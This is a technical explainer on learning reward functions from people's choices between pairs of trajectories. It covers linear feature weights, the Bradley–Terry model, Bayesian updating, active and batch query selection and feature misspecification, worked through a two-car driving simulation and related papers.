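# Learning Reward Functions from Trajectory Comparisons: Linear Weights and Learned Features

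## Trajectories, features and comparisons

Preference-based reward learning methods use a person's choices to infer how that person wants a robot or other automated agent to behave. The person watches two short examples of behaviour, such as two ways for a car to pass another car, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses several dozen such choices to fit a *reward function*, which gives higher scores to behaviour the person prefers. Planning software can then search for the highest-scoring behaviour, including in situations the person never judged.

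Much of the work in robotics assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few quantities an engineer picked beforehand, such as speed or distance to the nearest car. Only the weights then have to be learned from the person's choices. How well this works depends on whether the engineer picked the right quantities, so researchers have also tried to learn some or all of them from the person's choices.

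### Why people compare instead of scoring or demonstrating

An engineer could write the reward function by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reproduces an example from CARLA, a driving simulator. The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress towards its goal and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It loses 0.00002 times any increase in collision damage (on a scale from 0 to 1), and 2 times any increase in the share of the car that overlaps the sidewalk or the other lane. It is sensible for a driver to care about all five quantities, but the numbers they are multiplied by are much harder to judge. With the numbers as printed, wrecking the car completely loses the car as many points as giving up a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress, although a collision also ends the episode, so the car can't earn any more points.

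People are bad at assigning numerical rewards. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, the paper that began the line of driving research described below, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) note that it is hard to say how much reward an action or trajectory should get. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) go further in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, writing that people cannot and do not assign these values reliably.

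A person can demonstrate the task instead of giving numbers, and an algorithm then infers a reward that would explain the demonstration. But a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer, and few people can safely demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, note that habits and biases can also pull a demonstration away from what the demonstrator wants. They cite a 2017 study by Basu and colleagues, which suggested that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, and so would dislike one that copied them faithfully.

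Other kinds of feedback also have drawbacks. In their paper on *APReL*, a software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) observe that pushing a moving robot into place can be unsafe, that spoken instructions leave out detail about how to do the task, and that ratings demand more mental effort than comparisons do.

Comparisons are easy to answer, but each answer carries at most one bit of information. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) had people teach a robot to serve a drink, either by choosing between two trajectories (with "about equal" as a third option) or by moving a slider to show how strongly they preferred one. In one study, 18 participants rated the choices 4.5 out of 5 for ease and the slider 3.8; in a second study with 14 participants, the ratings were 4.6 and 3.6. However, the model learned from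 slider answers predicted further slider answers better than the model learned from choices. Because each choice carries so little information, it matters which pairs the person sees, and much of the literature concerns *active querying*, which means choosing the next pair according to what the model is still uncertain about.

### The linear reward model

A *state*, written x, is a list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. An *action* is a control input, such as a turn of the steering wheel. A *trajectory*, written τ, is a sequence of states (and actions), such as a few seconds of driving. In a deterministic simulator, the starting state and the actions determine the rest of the trajectory, so an algorithm can produce a new trajectory by choosing new actions. In a *comparison query*, a person sees two trajectories, τ_A and τ_B, and chooses the better one.

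A *feature* is a number computed from a state or a trajectory. If a designer wrote its formula before collecting any comparisons, it is a *hand-coded feature*. If an algorithm fitted the formula to data, usually in the form of a neural network, it is a *learned feature*. Write φ(x) for the list of all the features of state x, and w for a list of *weights*, one per feature, which say how much each feature counts. The *linear reward model* gives each state the reward

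r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x).

The reward of a trajectory is the total over its states. Because the weights are the same at every time step, they come out of the sum:

R(τ) = Σₜ w·φ(xₜ) = w·Σₜ φ(xₜ) = w·Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = Σₜ φ(xₜ).

The model represents each trajectory, whatever its length, as one short list of feature totals. Some papers average the features over the trajectory instead of summing them. For trajectories of equal length, averaging divides every total by the same number, which changes the scale of the weights but not which trajectory scores higher.

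A designer can also define Φ directly on the whole trajectory, without first defining features for each state. Wilde and colleagues do this in an extended version of the driving task, which has ten features instead of four. The new features include the closest approach to the other car and the lane in which the robot car ends up. Neither is a sum over states, since a near miss that lasts a tenth of a second barely changes a sum and the final lane depends only on the last state.

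The reward is linear in the features, but the features themselves can be any function of the state, and all four of the driving features below are nonlinear. A linear reward can't represent interactions between its features. For example, if a person minds speed only when another car is near, no weighted sum of a speed feature and a distance feature can express this preference, because the speed term contributes the same amount wherever the other car is. The designer would have to notice the pattern and add a feature that combines speed and distance.

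Under this model, preferring τ_A to τ_B means that w·(Φ(τ_A) − Φ(τ_B)) is positive. People make mistakes, so in practice researchers replace this rule with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing τ_A rises smoothly with its reward minus that of τ_B.

### The driving simulation

The central example is a small two-dimensional driving simulation, a problem that Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017 and several groups reused. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) used it to test whether an extra learned feature improves on hand-coded ones. A human-driven car starts in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road and moves into the middle lane, following the same path every time. Each comparison query shows two trajectories for a second car on the road, the robot car.

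The state consists of eight numbers: each car's position x across the road, position y along the road, heading θ and speed v. The subscript r marks the robot car and h the human-driven car. A heading of 90° points straight down the road, and the lane centres lie at x = −0.17, 0 and 0.17. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which the robot car receives five successive pairs of steering and acceleration values, each applied for ten time steps. These five pairs, or ten numbers, determine a trajectory.

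Katz and colleagues score the robot car's driving with four hand-coded features. They define each feature so that higher values are better, and they restrict the weights to nonnegative numbers. The lane formula in the table includes a correction, explained below.

| Feature | Formula | Best value | Poor value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane | exp(−30d²), where d is the distance from x_r to the nearest lane centre | 1, at a lane centre | near 0, far off the road |
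| Keeping speed | −(v_r − 1)² | 0, at speed 1 | increasingly negative away from speed 1 |
| Heading | sin(θ_r) | 1, straight down the road | −1, facing backwards |
| Collision avoidance | −exp[−(7(x_r − x_h)² + 3(y_r − y_h)²)] | near 0, far from the other car | −1, in the same place as the other car |

The published lane formula is exp[min((x_r − 0.17)², x_r², (x_r + 0.17)²)], without a minus sign. The minimum is the squared distance to the nearest lane centre, so the feature grows as the car moves away from that centre. It equals 1 at a lane centre, about 1.007 midway between two lanes, and more beyond the edge of the road. With non-negative weights, this feature could never reward keeping to a lane.

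Related papers suggest a misprint. Bıyık and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions*, average exp(−30d²) over the trajectory, and Wilde and colleagues give the same expression apart from a constant divisor. With the minus sign, the feature falls from 1 at a lane centre to 0.81 midway between lanes, and to 0.42 one lane width outside the outermost lane centre. The minus sign follows from the stated rule that higher is better. Only the related papers support the factor of 30, but without it the feature would still be 0.99 midway between lanes, which is too flat to guide steering.

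The other three formulas are sound. The speed feature treats driving too slowly and driving too fast alike, so it is −0.04 at a speed of either 0.8 or 1.2. The heading feature is 0 when the car points sideways. *Asking Easy Questions* writes heading as the cosine of the angle between car and road, which is the same quantity with the angle measured from a different direction. It also writes the speed and collision features without their leading minus signs, because its weights can be negative.

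In the collision avoidance feature, the expression inside the exponential is a squared distance that gives more weight to a gap across the road than to an equal gap along it. The penalty therefore forms an oval around the other car, about one and a half times as long as it is wide. It is also very broad. A robot car directly alongside the other car, centred in the next lane, scores −0.82, close to the −1 for two cars in the same place. A robot car one unit behind in the same lane scores −0.05.

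In a hypothetical query, trajectories A and B tie on lane and heading. In A, the robot car hangs back, averaging −0.04 on speed and −0.05 on collision avoidance. In B, it drives at full speed alongside the other car, averaging 0 and −0.82. A's reward therefore exceeds B's by 0.77 times the collision weight minus 0.04 times the speed weight. If the model is right, someone who consistently chooses B must weight speed at least 19 times as heavily as collision avoidance. But that person may see no danger in a car in the next lane, and the four features cannot distinguish this belief from a willingness to risk a collision for speed.

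### What to fix and what to learn

Any two trajectories with the same feature totals receive the same reward, whatever the weights. In the driving simulation, for example, the four formulas leave out the human-driven car's speed and heading, as well as how jerkily the robot car moves. Being half a unit ahead of the human-driven car also counts the same as being half a unit behind it. Whoever sets up the learning problem therefore has to decide how much of φ a designer should specify.

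The simplest choice is to fix every feature by hand and learn only the weights. Here that leaves four numbers to find, each with a plain meaning. With a similar feature set, Bıyık and Sadigh found that 70 queries were enough to reach safe and sensible driving, in a test that held the speed fixed and optimised only the steering. The algorithm usually tracks a probability distribution over the weights, and the linear form also keeps that computation manageable. The drawback is limited *expressiveness*, the range of preferences that the model can represent. The model cannot learn a preference that depends on something outside the feature list, however many questions the person answers. Part of this limit comes from the weighted sum rather than the features. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Biyik, Huynh and colleagues (2020) relax that part by putting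 a flexible nonlinear function on top of hand-chosen features.

Katz and colleagues keep the hand-coded features and add a learned one, which they call a *mixed feature model*:

r(x) = w_hc·φ_hc(x) + w_nn·φ_nn(x).

The subscript hc marks the hand-coded part, and φ_nn is the output of a small neural network trained on the person's choices. The network can capture something the designer missed, while the hand-coded features keep their readable weights. But the network has about 600 parameters, compared with four weights in the hand-coded model, and they have to be learned from the same small number of one-bit answers. The network's output also has no predefined meaning, so someone has to plot it against speed, heading and position to see what it rewards. The designer also still has to write the hand-coded features.

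Learning all the features removes the need to hand-code any and gives the widest range of possible rewards. It also gives up the readable terms and the head start that a sensible hand-coded list provides. Katz and colleagues thought that a model with only neural-network features might perform well, but warned that it could need too much data to avoid *overfitting* (matching the answers already collected while predicting new ones badly). Someone must also still choose the network's inputs. The main network in their study received the robot car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its straight-line distance from the other car. No function of those four numbers can distinguish a car ahead from one the same distance behind.

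## Fitting the weights of a linear reward

Once a designer has fixed every feature, the person's answers only have to determine the weights. For each comparison query, the calculation needs just one list of numbers, the difference between the two trajectories' feature totals:

ψ = Φ(τ_A) − Φ(τ_B).

The difference in reward is then w·ψ. Two queries with the same ψ therefore count as the same question, even if the cars in them behave differently. To learn from the answers, an algorithm also needs a model that links w·ψ to the person's choice.

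### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model allows for human error by assuming that the log of the odds of choosing τ_A equals the difference in reward. If P is the probability of choosing τ_A, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = R(τ_A) − R(τ_B) = w·ψ.

Solving for P gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)) = σ(w·ψ),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R(τ_A)) produces the form that many papers print, exp(R(τ_A)) / (exp(R(τ_A)) + exp(R(τ_B))), which extends easily to a choice among three or more trajectories.

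Under this model, how often a person errs in comparing two trajectories depends only on the difference in their rewards. A person should err as often when comparing two near misses as when comparing two slightly different cruising speeds, if the rewards differ by the same amount. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but there is no strong reason to expect it to hold for people.

Some people also choose more carefully than others. A scale factor β, the *choice consistency*, represents this:

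P = σ(β w·ψ).

At β = 0 the person is tossing a coin. As β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the higher-reward trajectory.

### Logistic regression on feature differences

Suppose the person has answered N queries. Let ψᵢ be the feature difference in query i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the person chose τ_A and 0 if they chose τ_B. Leaving β at 1 for now, the usual way to fit w is to find the weights that make the observed answers most probable. This is the same as minimising

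L(w) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ ln σ(w·ψᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(w·ψᵢ))].

L(w) is the loss function of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. Here the inputs are the feature differences and the fitted coefficients are the reward weights. Logistic regression usually includes a constant term, but the reward model has no constant term because it would represent a person who favours whichever trajectory comes first, whatever it contains.

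The gradient of the loss is Σᵢ (σ(w·ψᵢ) − yᵢ)ψᵢ. For each comparison, a step downhill therefore moves w in the direction of the chosen trajectory's features minus the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected trajectory. A choice to which the model gave probability 0.95 barely changes the weights, while an improbable one changes them a lot. The loss is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum, but this guarantee does not hold if the reward is a neural network.

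Two things can still go wrong. If features rise and fall together across the queries, for example because the faster car is always the closer one, many different weights fit the answers about equally well. The other problem arises when some w agrees with every answer. Then 2w also agrees with every answer and gives each one a higher probability, and 3w gives a higher one still. The loss keeps falling as w gets longer, so no w minimizes it. This can easily happen with ten or twenty answers from a careful person, and the usual fix is to limit the length of w or penalize long ones.

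### What the answers can determine

Each possible w is a point in a space with one axis per feature. If the person makes no mistakes, choosing τ_A means that w·ψ > 0. The points where w·ψ = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin, at right angles to ψ, and the answer rules out the half-space of weights on the side where w·ψ < 0. After several answers, the remaining weights form a cone with flat sides and its tip at the origin.

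In a small example, the reward has two features, speed and clearance from other cars, both scored so that higher is better. Trajectory 1 is fast and close, with features (0.9, 0.2). Trajectory 2 is slower and leaves more room, with features (0.4, 0.8). The person picks trajectory 2. Subtracting the features of trajectory 1 from those of trajectory 2 gives (−0.5, 0.6), so 0.6 times the clearance weight must exceed 0.5 times the speed weight. If neither weight can be negative, the possible directions of w span 90 degrees, from all weight on speed to all weight on clearance. The person's choice rules out about 40 of those degrees. If each later query halved what was left, six more noiseless answers would narrow the direction to less than one degree. With more features, there are more directions to narrow down, which takes more queries.

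Some facts about the reward can't be learned from comparisons, however many questions the person answers. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's reward leaves the differences between rewards unchanged, so it doesn't change any answers. If the two trajectories in every query score the same on lane keeping, the lane-keeping weight never affects a predicted choice, so the data can't be used to estimate it.

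With noiseless answers, only the direction of w matters, because w and 2w rank all trajectories identically. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the length of w also affects the predicted probabilities, but only through the product βw, so doubling w and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the answers whether someone has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has mild preferences and chooses carefully.

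Researchers deal with this by fixing one of the two. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) effectively set β to 1 by leaving it out of the formula, and restrict w to a length of at most 1. The length of w then determines how consistent the predicted choices are, with a short w predicting nearly random answers. But the restriction also limits how consistent those choices can be. In the example above, the feature difference has a length of 0.78, so no permitted w can give either answer a probability above 0.69. The model therefore cannot fit someone who would pick trajectory 2 every time, unless the designer rescales the features or raises β.

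The relative sizes of the weights also need careful reading, because they depend on the units of the features. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two car routes. The short city route scores −1.8 for travel time and −2.0 for fuel use, and the highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A traveller who weights time twice as heavily as fuel still prefers the slower highway route, which has a weighted total of −5.4 against −5.6 for the city route. Calling time "twice as important" as fuel therefore means little without knowing what one unit of each represents.

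### Keeping a distribution over the weights

A single best-fitting w hides how little a few answers determine. Most of the robotics work therefore uses Bayesian inference, which keeps a probability for every possible w and revises it after each answer:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

The algorithm multiplies the old probability of each w by the probability of the answer given w, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

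Suppose the speed and clearance example has only three candidates, all equally likely at first. Candidate A, with weights (1, 0), rewards only speed. Candidate B has weights (0.6, 0.8), and candidate C, with weights (0, 1), rewards only clearance. The person picks trajectory 2.

| Candidate | Reward of 2 minus reward of 1 | Probability of picking 2 | Posterior | Posterior if β = 5 | Posterior if people never err |
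|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | −0.50 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B (0.6, 0.8) | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| C (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

With β = 1, the person's answer changes the probabilities only a little. If candidate A were correct, the person would still have made this "wrong" choice 38% of the time, so A keeps about a quarter of the probability. Multiplying the reward differences by 5 almost eliminates A. Assuming perfect answers eliminates A completely, which is dangerous because a single mistaken answer can then permanently exclude the person's true weights.

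The choice of β therefore determines how fast the posterior concentrates. If the person gave the matching answer to five separate queries with this feature difference, the posterior at β = 1 would be 0.05, 0.29 and 0.67. Five noisy answers lower the probability of A about as much as one reliable answer does. This calculation makes the usual assumption that the answers are independent given the weights. It would overcount the evidence if the person had remembered their earlier choice and repeated it.

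Real problems have infinitely many candidate weights, and the posterior has no simple formula, so the algorithms work with a random sample from it. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh use an adaptive Metropolis algorithm. It starts at some w and proposes a random step to a nearby one. If the new w has a higher posterior value, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. Over many steps, it visits each region roughly in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of posterior values, so it doesn't have to compute the rescaling constant. "Adaptive" means that it uses its earlier samples to adjust the size and shape of its steps.

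To speed up the sampling, Biyik and colleagues replace the logistic function with min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), where I is +1 if the person chose τ_A and −1 if they chose τ_B. Any w that agrees with the answer gets a value of 1, and a w that disagrees gets a lower value the more strongly it disagrees. In the three-candidate example, this gives 0.23 for A and 0.38 each for B and C. The clipped formula still penalises A, but it treats B and C the same because both agree with the answer.

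Sadigh and colleagues describe their own weighting of candidates as log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. This prevents the posterior from splitting into separate peaks. The logistic function and the clipped one are both log-concave, but the difference between them matters for choosing queries.

### Choosing the next query

A random pair of trajectories often provides little information, because the answer is obvious or earlier answers have already settled what the pair tests. Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm instead builds each query from scratch. After updating its distribution over w, it searches over two sequences of actions for the pair of trajectories with the highest expected usefulness. The simulator generates the trajectories from those actions, so every pair is consistent with the simulator's physics.

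In their driving simulations, this method approached the correct reward faster than methods that chose queries at random or picked them from a fixed set. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh's dissertation (2017), adds a variation in which the algorithms could choose feature differences directly, without finding trajectories that produce them. Choosing queries actively still helped, but building them from scratch no longer beat picking from a fixed set. A fixed set can cover the small space of feature differences quite well, and picking from it avoids local optima. The advantage of building queries therefore came from the difficulty of finding good pairs among physically possible trajectories.

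The dissertation also describes a user study. Each participant answered only ten queries, but the algorithm began from a reference distribution over the weights. Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate driving based on the learned weights, slightly altered weights and heavily altered weights. They tended to prefer the driving based on the learned weights. As Sadigh acknowledges, this did not show that the method could personalise driving, since most participants ended up with very similar weights. Ten answers were enough to adjust a sensible starting point, but the study doesn't show how many a person would need to give without one.

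#### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by *volume removal*. A Bayesian update multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the answer under that candidate, which lowers the total probability until it is rescaled. Volume removal picks the query with the largest expected drop in that total.

Let p be the average probability, over all current candidates, that the person chooses τ_A. If they do, a share p of the total remains and 1 − p disappears. If they choose τ_B, a share p disappears. The expected loss is therefore

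p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which reaches its maximum of one half when p = 0.5. Volume removal looks for queries whose answers it finds impossible to predict.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al.) proved that this criterion has an absurd solution, a query with two identical trajectories. In that case ψ is zero, so every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Then p = 0.5, and the query gets the highest possible score. Yet every candidate loses exactly half its probability, so rescaling restores the original distribution. With K options, the expected loss is 1 minus the sum of the squared average probabilities. Its maximum is 1 − 1/K, which K identical trajectories reach.

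Near-identical trajectories cause trouble too. Suppose a robot wants to know how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the right one. Volume removal cuts the range in half by asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same. To volume removal, this query is as good as one where half the candidates would certainly pick the first option and the other half would certainly pick the second. (The published proof squares each candidate's probabilities before averaging them. That would give the second kind of query a score of zero and contradict the paper's own example. Averaging first, as above, fixes this without changing the result.)

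Volume removal still worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to imperfect search. The search tends to stop at a local optimum, which is often more informative than the useless global one.

The proof also requires the probabilities of the possible answers to add up to 1, but the clipped formula's values don't. For an identical pair, the formula gives 1 for both answers, so neither answer removes any probability and the pair gets the lowest score instead of the highest. Whether volume removal has this flaw therefore depends on the choice model a program uses.

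#### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing the query with the greatest *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The gain can be written in two equivalent ways:

H(w) − E[H(w | answer)] = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)].

On the right-hand side, H(answer) is the algorithm's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The other term is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's weights were known, averaged over the candidate weights. This second term is large when the person would find the choice hard. A good query therefore has an answer that the algorithm can't predict but the person can give easily. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero. If each candidate makes the answer certain and the candidates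 split evenly between the two answers, the first term is 1 bit and the second is zero, so the gain is 1 bit.

The two rules behave differently on the three candidates from the earlier example. The table assumes the candidates are equally likely and β = 1.

| Query | Feature difference (speed, clearance) | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical trajectories | (0, 0) | 0.5000 | 0 bits |
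| Trajectories 1 and 2 | (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.4990 | 0.036 bits |
| A more extreme pair | (−1, 1) | 0.4994 | 0.108 bits |

Volume removal scores the three queries almost equally and ranks the useless one first. Information gain is three times as high for the more extreme pair as for trajectories 1 and 2, but 0.108 bits is still far below the one bit that a query could in principle yield. The assumed noise accounts for more of this shortfall than the choice of pair does. With β = 5, the query about trajectories 1 and 2 would yield 0.47 bits.

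Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal, since both average over the same sampled weights. In simulations, information gain led to faster learning, and people who used it with a Fetch robot (a mobile robot with an arm) found its questions easier to answer. Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", which further improved learning. Their method stops asking questions when the expected value of the next one no longer exceeds the burden of asking it, such as the person's time.

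All these methods are greedy, choosing the best next query without planning the ones after it, because planning a whole sequence is computationally intractable. If the queries come from a finite set and sampling errors are negligible, a greedy method needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many queries as the best possible sequence to gain a fraction 1 − ε of that sequence's information. For 90% of the information, that is at most 2.3 times as many. Sadigh and colleagues had proved a similar bound for volume removal, but the volume removed is a poor measure of learning if comparing identical trajectories can remove half of it at every step.

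Someone who only wants good driving may not need to know all the weights, so the APReL software library of Bıyık and colleagues also includes rules that aim to find the best trajectory quickly. Another of its rules, from Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, picks two likely but conflicting sets of weights and shows the person the best trajectory for each.

#### Asking in batches

Choosing queries one at a time makes people wait, because the computer has to draw new samples and solve a new optimisation problem after every answer. Participants in an earlier study complained about the delay, according to Biyik and colleagues' 2024 paper. Generating several queries at once shortens the wait and lets several people with similar preferences answer in parallel. But the computer can't use the answers to a batch to choose other queries in that batch, so the person may have to answer more queries in total.

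The batch methods in APReL start with a larger set of high-scoring queries and select a varied subset, because the ten highest-scoring queries would be nearly identical and most would be redundant after the first answer. One method groups similar queries and takes the most central one from each group. Another repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the less informative one. Of the simpler methods, this one often learns the most per query.

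Biyik and colleagues get their best results from a *determinantal point process*, a model that assigns higher probability to varied sets. In its standard form, two queries with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s receive a joint score of q₁²q₂²(1 − s²). If their similarity is 0.9, they score only 19% of what two unrelated queries of the same quality would. The score reflects both informativeness and variety, and the algorithm looks for the batch that scores highest.

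### How few comparisons can be enough

A choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, so an algorithm needs at least ten answers to tell apart 1,000 equally likely settings of the weights, however it chooses the queries, and more if the answers are noisy.

Richer answers can lower it greatly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider graded answers, where the learner receives the exact Bradley–Terry probability of preferring one trajectory to the other in each pair, such as 0.545, instead of a simple choice. They prove that, when the reward is linear in p features, such comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories can recover the weights exactly. For the four driving features, that would mean five trajectories.

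This is because taking the log-odds of a graded answer undoes the logistic function and gives the reward difference, so each comparison yields an equation w·ψ = ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the answer. Suppose the true weights are those of candidate B, (0.6, 0.8), and the learner doesn't know this. Trajectory 3 has features (0.9, 0.7), with the same speed as trajectory 1 and 0.5 more clearance. A graded answer of 0.599 for trajectory 3 over trajectory 1 gives a reward difference of 0.4, so the clearance weight must be 0.8. An answer of 0.545 for trajectory 2 over trajectory 1 gives a difference of 0.18, and since the clearance weight is known, the speed weight must be 0.6. The three trajectories determine both the direction and the length of the weight vector because the answers are on a fixed scale with β = 1.

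The theorem also requires that the fitting procedure reach the minimum of its loss and that the trajectories differ in enough independent ways. Formally, a table with one row of feature totals per trajectory and an extra column of ones must have rank p + 1. If every trajectory had the same total for one feature, the rank would be too low and that feature's weight could not be determined. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that people normally don't know whether the reward is linear in the features or which comparisons to choose, so in practice a learner needs many more than p + 1 comparisons.

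People also cannot report that they prefer one trajectory with a probability of 0.545. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate both trajectories and using the ratings in place of the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. A one-point gap would then always count as a probability of 0.73 and a two-point gap as 0.88, whatever the person meant by a point. If people only choose which trajectory they prefer, comparing three trajectories reveals at most how a person ranks them, and a range of weights fits any one ranking.

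The result extends to new trajectories because the reward is linear. A linear model has only p unknown weights, and once these are right, it gives every trajectory the right reward, provided the features are also right. For rewards of any other form, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove only that if a chain of graded comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data, a perfectly fitted model gives those trajectories the right rewards, apart from a shared constant. The model may still be wrong about every trajectory outside the data.

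Bıyık and Sadigh's 70 driving queries are a more realistic guide for ordinary choices than the theorem's five trajectories, though they too came from a simulation.

### Linear weights in 2026

Researchers still fit linear weights, even when large language models (LLMs) supply the features. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method called EARS for tasks in which trying out behaviour is slow or dangerous. Two LLMs discuss the task, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. They produce a short list of features as code, along with a guess at the range of each feature's total. EARS then draws "imagined trajectories", which are lists of feature totals chosen at random within those ranges, and asks for preferences between them. Under the linear model, a trajectory affects the preference only through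 its feature totals, so EARS doesn't need the trajectory itself.

Some imagined trajectories may be physically impossible. To keep the comparisons manageable, EARS only asks about pairs that differ in at most two features. It then fits the weights in one of two ways. For noisy answers it minimises the logistic regression loss above. For answers that it assumes contain no mistakes, it uses a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which all the constraints are linear. The program looks for any w that satisfies

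- w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ ε, when the answer favours trajectory 1,
- w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≤ −ε, when it favours trajectory 2,
- w·(Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0, when it is a tie,
- |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ B.

(The paper prints ε instead of −ε in the second line, which would let through weights that slightly favour the rejected trajectory. Its main logistic loss also has the two labels swapped, though the version in the appendix is correct.)

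These constraints are the half-spaces from earlier with a small margin ε added, and each tie confines w to a hyperplane. The margin rules out the trivial solution w = 0. The limit B keeps w from growing without bound. Only the ratio of B to ε matters, because multiplying both by ten just makes w ten times longer. All weights that satisfy the constraints are equally good solutions, so the solution need not be unique. If two answers contradict each other, there is no solution.

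EARS also uses the linear program to choose which question to ask next. For each candidate pair of trajectories, it finds the smallest and largest reward difference that any remaining w allows. If one is negative and the other positive, the remaining weights don't all rank the same trajectory higher, and the gap between the two numbers measures how much their reward differences vary. If both have the same sign, every remaining w gives the same ranking, so the question is pointless. When EARS assumes noisy answers, it instead trains a group of reward models and picks the pair on which their predicted probabilities vary most.

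Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and controlling a fleet of cars on a highway, with two target rewards for each task. They measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 trajectories matched the target's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. EARS learned from 1,000 noiseless or 2,000 noisy preferences simulated from the target rewards. It usually did better than a reward function written entirely by an LLM, and it needed far fewer preferences than a neural network trained on real trajectories.

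Those results probably overstate how well the method works. The target rewards apply to real behaviour, so the researchers had to build a substitute that could score imagined trajectories. They fitted this substitute to the target's ranking of the same 500 trajectories later used for the test.

In a separate experiment, an LLM answered the comparisons from a written description of the goals, which avoids this problem. For one of the insulin targets, the match was 0.85, compared with 0.27 when an LLM wrote the reward directly from the same description. On the highway, with a very detailed description, the match was 0.97 when the target was to maximise average speed, but only 0.20 when the target traded speed off against safe distances. The low score could come from poor features or poor answers, and this experiment can't show which. No people answered the comparisons, so it is also unknown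 whether people can sensibly judge a list of feature totals without watching any behaviour.

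## How hand-coded features fail and how to detect it

When a learned reward predicts a person's choices badly, the person may have answered carelessly, the algorithm may have had too few answers, or the features may be unable to express what the person wants. The last problem is *misspecification*, in which no setting of the model's parameters matches the person's preferences. Katz and colleagues list three difficulties in designing features: covering what matters to a person, capturing the differences between people, and finding the right formula for each feature. Summing features over time creates a fourth difficulty.

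### A formula with the wrong shape

Suppose speed, v, is the only feature, and a person prefers driving at 0.6 to driving at either 0.2 or 1.0. If the reward is w × v, the first preference requires 0.4w > 0 and the second requires −0.4w > 0, so w would have to be both positive and negative. Logistic regression on these two comparisons gives w = 0, so the model assigns each option a probability of 0.5 in every comparison. Someone reading that weight would conclude that the person doesn't care about speed.

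Adding v² as a second feature solves the problem. With a weight of 1.2 on v and −1 on v², the rewards at speeds 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 are 0.20, 0.36 and 0.20. The reward is still linear in its features, but it now peaks at a speed set by the ratio of the two weights. The program has to square the speed at each time step before averaging. A car that alternates between 0.2 and 1.0 has an average speed of 0.6, but its average v² is 0.52, not 0.6² = 0.36, so it gets the lower reward of 0.20.

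The driving simulation has this fault in a milder form. Katz and colleagues' speed feature, −(v − 1)², expands to 2v − v² − 1, which fixes the ratio between the coefficients of v and v², and so fixes the preferred speed at 1. A larger weight makes the peak steeper but can't move it. The feature is −0.16 at speed 0.6 and 0 at speed 1, so no non-negative weight can rank 0.6 above 1. If v and −v² were separate features, the person's answers could determine the preferred speed.

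These examples follow from a general limit on linear rewards. Each trajectory the car could drive is a point whose coordinates are its feature totals. From any point in the interior of the region these points form, a small step in the direction of w stays inside the region and raises the reward. So unless all the weights are zero, a linear reward is maximised only at the edge, and a planner will never choose a behaviour in the interior, even if it is someone's favourite. When speed is the only feature, a speed of 0.6 lies in the interior of the range from 0 to 1. Adding v² as a second feature puts every constant speed on a curve at the edge of the region.

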